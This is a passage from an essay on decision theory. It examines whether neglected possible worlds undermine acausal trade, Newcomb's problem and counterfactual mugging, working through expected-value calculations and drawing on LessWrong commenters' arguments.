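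Information about possible worlds is worth very little if those worlds have almost no weight. One commenter replied to a story about a distant civilisation that will give money to charity if you leave an apple in a certain place. Suppose that such civilisations make up 10^−100 of the total, and that half of them hate apples in places like that and would support the "Puppy-Kicking Foundation" instead. You don't know which reaction is more likely, and the commenter thought that finding out wouldn't justify even a nanosecond of computing by a single atom.

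Other people refuse to settle on a single expected value. In a discussion of cooperation across a very large universe, a commenter imagined an agent who gives a 10% probability to the view that her choices matter through correlated agents elsewhere. If that view is right, she puts the expected value of some act anywhere between −5 × 10^50 and 10^51. If it is wrong, the act is worth 10^20. Her overall estimate then runs from about −5 × 10^49 to 10^50, so she can't say whether to perform the act, even though its ordinary effects are good.

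The same commenter thought that someone who does give a precise value to the correlated effects should be suspicious if it is almost exactly zero. Even slight evidence for one side applies to a huge number of worlds, so it should push the total far from zero. This is a good reason to doubt that the effects balance exactly, but it doesn't help TOM decide, because TOM doesn't know which side the evidence favours.

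### A survey of programs

Porter wasn't satisfied with the reply that the effects needn't balance. He insisted that the nearby possible worlds contain agents for whom the logic of the trade fails, and complained that nobody seemed to have thought about them. In the next comment on LucasSloan's page, cousin_it's side turned to Porter's other points.

A later LessWrong commenter granted that acausal trade makes sense given enough assumptions: some universes contain intelligent beings, some of those beings discover the correct theory of the multiverse, and some of those want to coordinate with others they can only infer. To find out how often this happens, the commenter suggested starting with every well-formed program in a very simple programming language, rather than with agents chosen because they coordinate, and asking whether any networks of acausal trade would arise. The commenter suspected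 that such networks might be very rare, and that programs "trading" with non-existent partners by mistake might vastly outnumber them.

If the scenarios leave out most possible worlds, trade would be a bad bet. Suppose 100 programs each spend 1 unit writing poems for a distant partner. Ninety-nine are wrong about the partner, and one has an honest partner that responds with proofs worth 3 units. Together the programs lose 97 units, so a program that can't tell whether its own partner is real should write no poems.

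The survey would be very difficult. If programs are strings of binary digits, there are about 2.5 × 10^30 strings with up to 100 digits, and a program that could reason about a multiverse would probably be much longer. No general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will finish running, so researchers would have to stop each one after a fixed number of steps. They would also need to decide what counts as a trade and whether to give shorter programs more weight, and their results might depend on the programming language they used.

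Even a partial survey would provide evidence of how common cooperative programs are, which the existing examples don't. FairBot, for instance, cooperates because its designers wrote it to. The survey could also support acausal trade if it found that programs with real partners outnumber the deluded ones.

### Whether the criticism proves too much

Ordinary acts also have opposite effects in some possible worlds. If you give a thirsty stranger a glass of water, you might save a future murderer. In some worlds, water has been harmless until today and will be poisonous tomorrow. If the possibility of an opposite effect made an act pointless, we would have no reason to do anything. We drink water because experience gives us good reason to assign very little weight to worlds where it is about to become poisonous. The criticism is therefore strongest where we have no such evidence for discounting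 the opposite effect.

Newcomb's problem has a neglected world of its own, with a contrary Predictor that fills box B only if it expects the player to take both boxes. Let u be the probability of the usual Predictor and v the probability of the contrary one, and suppose that neither makes mistakes. If there is no Predictor, box B is empty. The expected values are:

- one-boxing: 1,000,000u
- two-boxing: 1,000 + 1,000,000v

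One-boxing is better when u − v exceeds 0.1%. The calculation is the same as for blackmail, with a cost of $1,000 and $1,000,000 at stake. If the Predictor must be either accurate or contrary, u has to exceed 50.05%, the same threshold as for the accuracy of a Predictor that makes mistakes. But the player has watched a thousand games, and any one of them would have exposed a contrary Predictor. Even the commenter who invented EGBERT-2 accepts that belief in an accurate predictor can be reasonable, for instance if you are a program and the predictor has a copy of you.

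Porter took Newcomb's problem more seriously than acausal trade, though he distrusted examples with perfect predictors. He wanted to start with a predictor no better than chance and increase its accuracy until causal decision theory went wrong. A user called SilasBarta replied that, to reach the usual threshold, the predictor needs less than a millionth of a bit of information about how the player decides. Porter thought this made it sound as if a human could play the Predictor. He would still have been wary of crediting the timeless theory with the one-boxers' winnings, because the two players might coordinate just by sharing concepts.

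His method works for the blackmail scenario too. If p equals q, you should refuse, but raising p far enough makes paying the better choice. Researchers could measure the accuracy of human predictors in an experiment, but nobody can run one to measure how likely EGBERT is compared with EGBERT-2.

The criticism only slightly weakens the case for acausal trade between agents who have evidence about each other, such as programs that can read each other's code. Such evidence might sometimes be available over cosmic distances too. One commenter describes probes spreading through an expanding universe, each able to see light from galaxies it can never reach. The probes learn about one another's regions from this light, and many conclude that they would be better off if they swapped places. Each then does what the others want if its simulations suggest that they will reciprocate. The commenter admits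 that the example is convoluted and may seem rigged, but these probes do have a reason to give more weight to some possible partners than to others.

Without such evidence, you might hope to avoid the problem by choosing your trading partners. One LessWrong user argued that imagining a particular trade already narrows the field from all plausible agents to those who would accept it. That identifies the agents you want to deal with, but the others can still predict what you will do. If you leave an apple for a civilisation that wants it there, a civilisation that hates apples in such places can also respond. You still need a reason to think the first kind has more weight.

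The criticism has a different effect on the idea of a vote among possible selves. Updateless decision theory already requires an agent to consider every world her policy affects, so someone who considers only a few is misapplying it. But the theory also makes it harder to dismiss a neglected world. Suppose Omega asks you for $100 in counterfactual mugging, but there might instead be a silent being that never appears to anyone and gives $10,000 to people who would refuse Omega. If you give Omega a weight of u and the silent being a weight of v before Omega appears, then paying is worth 4,950u, averaged over both results of the coin toss, and refusing is worth 10,000v. You should pay only if u is more than about twice v.

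An updateless agent keeps the weights she had before she met Omega, when Omega and the silent being were equally hypothetical. The meeting therefore doesn't settle the question, even though it gives her excellent evidence that Omega exists and none that the silent being does. If nothing constrains those weights, she can find a possible being to justify almost any policy, including Carlsmith's offering to impossible gods.
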